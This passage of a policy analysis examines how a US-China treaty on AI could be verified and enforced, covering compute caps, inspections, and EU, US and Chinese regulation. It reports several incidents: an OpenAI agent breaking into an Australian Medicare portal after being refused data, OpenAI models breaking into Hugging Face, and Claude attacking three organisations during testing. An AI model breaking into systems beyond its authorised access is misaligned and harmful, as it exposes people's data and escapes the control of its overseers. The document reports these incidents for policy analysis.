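The draft would mostly hold the two powers to limits they negotiate themselves, with support from a technical staff. Every other country would come much closer to delegating control over its limits, because it would have to obey decisions it couldn't veto. The draft resembles the NPT in this respect. States that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while states that stayed out would lose access to them and might face sanctions or even action to disrupt their AI projects.

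The veto makes the draft weakest against the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to restrain. If someone found a way to train dangerous models with much less computing, the director-general could lower the limit at once, but the lower limit would lapse after 30 days if either country objected. The article on the Council also requires it to decide by consensus and makes it responsible for approving challenge inspections. Read by itself, that article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of that treaty's council.

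But I doubt either government would sign without a veto, and Scher and colleagues designed the Council to reflect the power the two countries already have. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

### Cheaper training and scattered chips

A limit on computing becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Under their assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100 chips needs two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

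Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven. Newer "reasoning" models can give better answers by working longer on each one, without another large training run, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them.

In response, the draft lets officials lower the limits and bans research that would make training more efficient. The ban undermines the main attraction of regulating compute, which was that nobody had to police ideas and software. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence could reveal what they were working on. That may be possible in an open society, but the Soviet germ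 weapons programme probably employed tens of thousands of people too, and Western governments didn't learn its true size until one of its directors defected.

A developer could also split one training run among many small sites. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task, and it bans research into training across scattered sites. Such a run would still be difficult to find, because each site might look harmless and its owner might not know what the others were doing. Ansari reports that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when developers spread the work over several providers.

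### Secrets inside the data centre

The transparency–security trade-off applies to data centres because one building may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that even a narrow check on computing could show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better software for analysing computing records would help inspectors catch cheating, but also learn things the treaty does not need to reveal.

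Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government afraid of spying restricts access, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Critics in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more inspections, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

The current talks already show a mild form of this. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China therefore has as good a reason to be careful about what it says as the United States has to take part.

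Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Military and intelligence agencies would probably insist on this. But a secret military data centre is one of the most likely places for a government to hide a forbidden project, so the exception would weaken the treaty where inspections are most needed.

### No agreement about the danger

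Even perfect inspections wouldn't help if the American and Chinese governments saw no reason to stop. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before they met. Xi gives up less by taking his position than Trump would, because a general slowdown would help whichever country was behind.

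Researchers also disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much this disagreement matters. In the earlier example, controlling everything in dispute forever is worth 10. Suppose a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control nearly everything from then on, so winning is worth 9 more than being caught. If each period of secret work has a 10% chance of success, a detection rate of about 33% is still enough to deter the government from trying.

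Now suppose the chance of success is 50%, because the chips and most of the code already exist. One period of cheating then brings an expected gain of 3.95, while the expected loss is at most 1.8 even if detection is certain, so no inspection system could make the treaty hold. The parties would have to make cheating take longer to succeed, for example by destroying chips, or punish it much more severely.

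If both governments thought superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, neither would see anything to gain from cheating. They would be in roughly the position of Nixon's advisers, who thought germ weapons were useless. But the Soviet Union disagreed, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no way to find that out. A government that signed an AI treaty out of fear would still want to check whether its rival was equally afraid.

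### A promise to warn

Daley examines a weaker bargain, in which the two countries would tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size but remain free to carry it out. National laws would require AI developers and cloud companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Hiding a run would break the agreement, whether or not the resulting model was dangerous.

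A requirement to declare large training runs is easier to accept than a cap because neither side has to give up a technology it wants. Cheating is also less tempting, since a state that declares a run gets the same model and loses only the chance to surprise its rival. The parties could set the threshold high, for instance at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the necessary data centres are large enough to find. They wouldn't need to agree on whether AI could cause extinction, as long as each wanted to avoid being surprised by the other.

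The bargain depends on how long a lead lasts. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become a permanent monopoly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so leads may well be short. But if the leading country thought six months was enough to secure a permanent monopoly, it would have no reason to give a warning.

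Warning also does much less than a cap. It could keep one government from panicking over exaggerated rumours about the other's progress, but it could also make a race worse by showing the slower country how far behind it was. If the main danger is that nobody can control the most advanced systems, two countries could scrupulously warn each other and still both build one. Scher and colleagues see transparency as an early stage towards their full treaty. Moving from transparency to the treaty would be a large step, because each side would have to give up models it had been free to build.

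As an even smaller first step, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that American and Chinese experts share ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control. The two governments could do this through their existing dialogue, without inspections.

For a warning agreement, Daley wants both countries to test monitoring equipment together before they take firm positions on a treaty, to measure what it could detect and how much sensitive information it would reveal. He cites nuclear testing, where an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. He thinks the work on AI has to go faster.

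Even after testing verification methods, states would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

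Inspectors would also have to detect violations of an AI treaty quickly. The draft superintelligence agreement asks states to update their lists of chips every 90 days, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. If inspectors discovered the run after that, the model would already exist, and someone might have copied it.

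## Could governments make AI developers obey a treaty?

Governments could probably make the biggest AI developers obey a limit on large training runs, because only a few companies can pay for such runs and officials know who they are. But as of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that lets officials stop a run before it finishes. Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose information.

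Like the BWC, an AI treaty would depend on each member state to implement it through its own laws and agencies. If the United States ratified a treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, Congress would have to ban developers from exceeding the cap, require them to declare large runs in advance, give inspectors the right to enter data centres and authorise an agency to halt a run.

### What regulators can demand now

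| Authority | Must developers disclose anything? | Can officials stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, to the European Commission | No, but they can keep the finished model off the European market |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, safety plans and serious incidents | No |
| US federal government | No general duty | No general power |
| China | Yes, before a public release | Not under its published AI rules, but the Communist Party has informal power over companies |

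The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for Europe will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in training. This notice is close to the declaration a treaty would need. But the Commission can't switch off the chips, which are mostly in other countries.

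The first test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission has so far only asked the companies for information, but Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that it is preparing formal investigations of both, which could open in December or slip to January.

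*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. The Commission might still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The same exemption would be an obstacle to a training cap, because a developer trains a model before releasing it and may never release it.

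Three American states have laws regulating the most advanced AI models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

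These fines are small relative to the companies' sales. A company that sells $50 billion worth of services a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. Even the EU maximum might not be enough to enforce a training cap. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company expects to gain. If breaking the cap were worth $1 billion and regulators caught 40% of violators, the fine would have to be more than $2.5 billion. The power to halt a training run matters more than the size of the fine, because a company would already have the model by the time it paid.

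Congress has passed no equivalent of the state laws. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development*, 2026). The most drastic is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute, which opposes the bill, describes it as comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing (*The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, 2026). A much milder proposal would have a federal centre test every frontier model before release. But the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

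The politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Mike Johnson, the current Republican Speaker of the House, has said that companies are responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Any new law would also have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

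Presidents can impose some rules on AI developers without Congress, but their successors can revoke them. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their largest training runs, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A treaty might make a lasting law easier to pass, since 67 senators who had voted for a cap would probably also vote to enforce it. Still, the United States took fifteen years after joining the BWC to make biological weapons a federal crime.

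### Orders from Beijing

China's main rules on AI apply when a product reaches the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover most training.

China's Communist Party doesn't need a specific law to stop a company, though. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale up to then, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do this could probably stop any AI training run it knew about.

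China's central government might not know if a developer broke the treaty. Beijing leaves much day-to-day enforcement to local governments, whose leaders gain from growth, investment and prestige. During a campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local factories. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province that is proud of its AI company, or has spent heavily on data centres, would have similar reasons to ignore violations. The national agencies that oversee AI also tend to enforce their rules in bursts, when the leadership makes an issue a priority.

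Civil nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. China's nuclear regulators aren't independent, because they work inside ministries led by the party, but they are competent and work with IAEA inspectors. A treaty could likewise require China to have skilled national regulators and accept some foreign inspection, without requiring an independent agency. The party also has committees inside many technology companies, which could report violations if the leadership wanted to know about them.

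None of this would help if the leadership itself decided to break the treaty, as happened with the Soviet germ programme, or if an American president ordered a secret military project that broke it.

### The Australian health portal

Even strong legal powers are of little use if nobody knows an incident has happened. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get restricted data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

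Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff didn't see it for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

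OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

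The email came 83 days after the breach. With New York's 72-hour rule, Australia might have learned of the breach about 26 days sooner. The rule could not have shortened the first 54 days, because the developer had not yet noticed the breach. California's rule might not have applied, since it covers a loss of control over a model mainly when someone is killed or injured.

A cap on training runs wouldn't have covered this incident either. Treaty limits on what agents may do would require developers to monitor their agents much more closely, and while they work. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that would refuse to violate a chosen treaty, considers only agents deployed by states, not by private companies. Australia's government has set up a taskforce and is planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

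### What an outside evaluator could publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got much better access to a developer than most governments have. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They reviewed internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

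Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern and a commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off, because publishing a way to do AI research faster would help everyone else use it.

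The redactions can change what readers conclude. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and said that a higher figure was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

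A regulator with the right to demand documents could read the evidence redacted for the public and keep it confidential, as drug regulators do with trade secrets. But it would need staff who could interpret that evidence, and even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what much of it meant. METR also had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a treaty could hardly rely on the consent of the companies it was meant to restrain.

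### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make some of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training.

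A training cap would require that last power, which no American regulator now has. But Amodei isn't proposing a cap or a pause. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. Parekh reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, an assumption Häggström calls optimistic, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed legal wait.

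David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October he had criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

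Sacks has a point about the threshold. By the previous section's estimates, 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. At 2025 prices those chips cost around $31 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Audits and embedded evaluators would burden such a company much more than Anthropic. Congress could avoid this by exempting small companies, as New York does for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less.

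The charge fits other parts of the plan less well. A mandatory wait would mostly slow down the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and let courts keep holding developers liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. A company trying to protect itself from regulation would more likely ask Congress to override the states. Anthropic may well benefit from some of these rules, but that doesn't make them bad.

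### Five companies or thousands of laboratories

AI differs from biology in several ways that matter to a national regulator.

| | Frontier AI | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Roughly five leading developers | Thousands of laboratories |
| Visibility | Large data centres are hard to hide, but what agents do inside them is hard to see | A small laboratory can fit in a warehouse |
| Cost of entry | Very high for the largest training runs | Low for basic equipment, though skill is scarce |
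| State dependence | High, for economic growth and military advantage | High for vaccine makers and biodefence, low for most single laboratories |
| Copies | Anyone can copy a published model in minutes | Microbes multiply, but someone has to keep them alive and handle them |

The first three rows mostly favour AI regulators. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right that there are roughly five frontier developers, a government with sixty inspectors could station a dozen at each. No country could do that for all its biology laboratories. The developers also have a lot of revenue to lose, and regulators know where to find them, whereas the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley was in a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Even without new inspectors, a government could question every developer in a week.

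One argument that governments couldn't is that developers have more expertise and money than regulators. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that regulators lack the computing power, technical staff and legal authority to evaluate models independently, so they rely on what developers tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major developers spend in a week. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a regulator can inspect a company without matching its spending. But inspections require technical experts, and the companies can offer them far higher salaries.

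Governments also want what these companies make. Officials who think they are racing a rival country will hesitate to halt a training run that might put them ahead, though few would hesitate to close an unlicensed germ laboratory. Chatham House thinks the United States currently prefers to shield its AI industry from any regulation. Governments can easily monitor a small number of companies, but they will find it harder to punish a company they depend on.

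The other serious difficulty is that models can be copied. Some developers, such as DeepSeek with R1, release open-weight models, which means they publish the numbers that make up the trained model (its weights) so that anyone can download and run it. Police can destroy a freezer full of anthrax, but no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so enforcement has to work before publication. Theft of an unpublished model's weights creates the same problem.

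Large training runs are probably easier to police at home than biological research, if a government passes the necessary law and wants to use it. The use of existing models looks at least as hard to police as biology, and training may also become harder to police. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A company with 1,000 H100s could train it in about six weeks, and regulators would have many more than five companies to watch.
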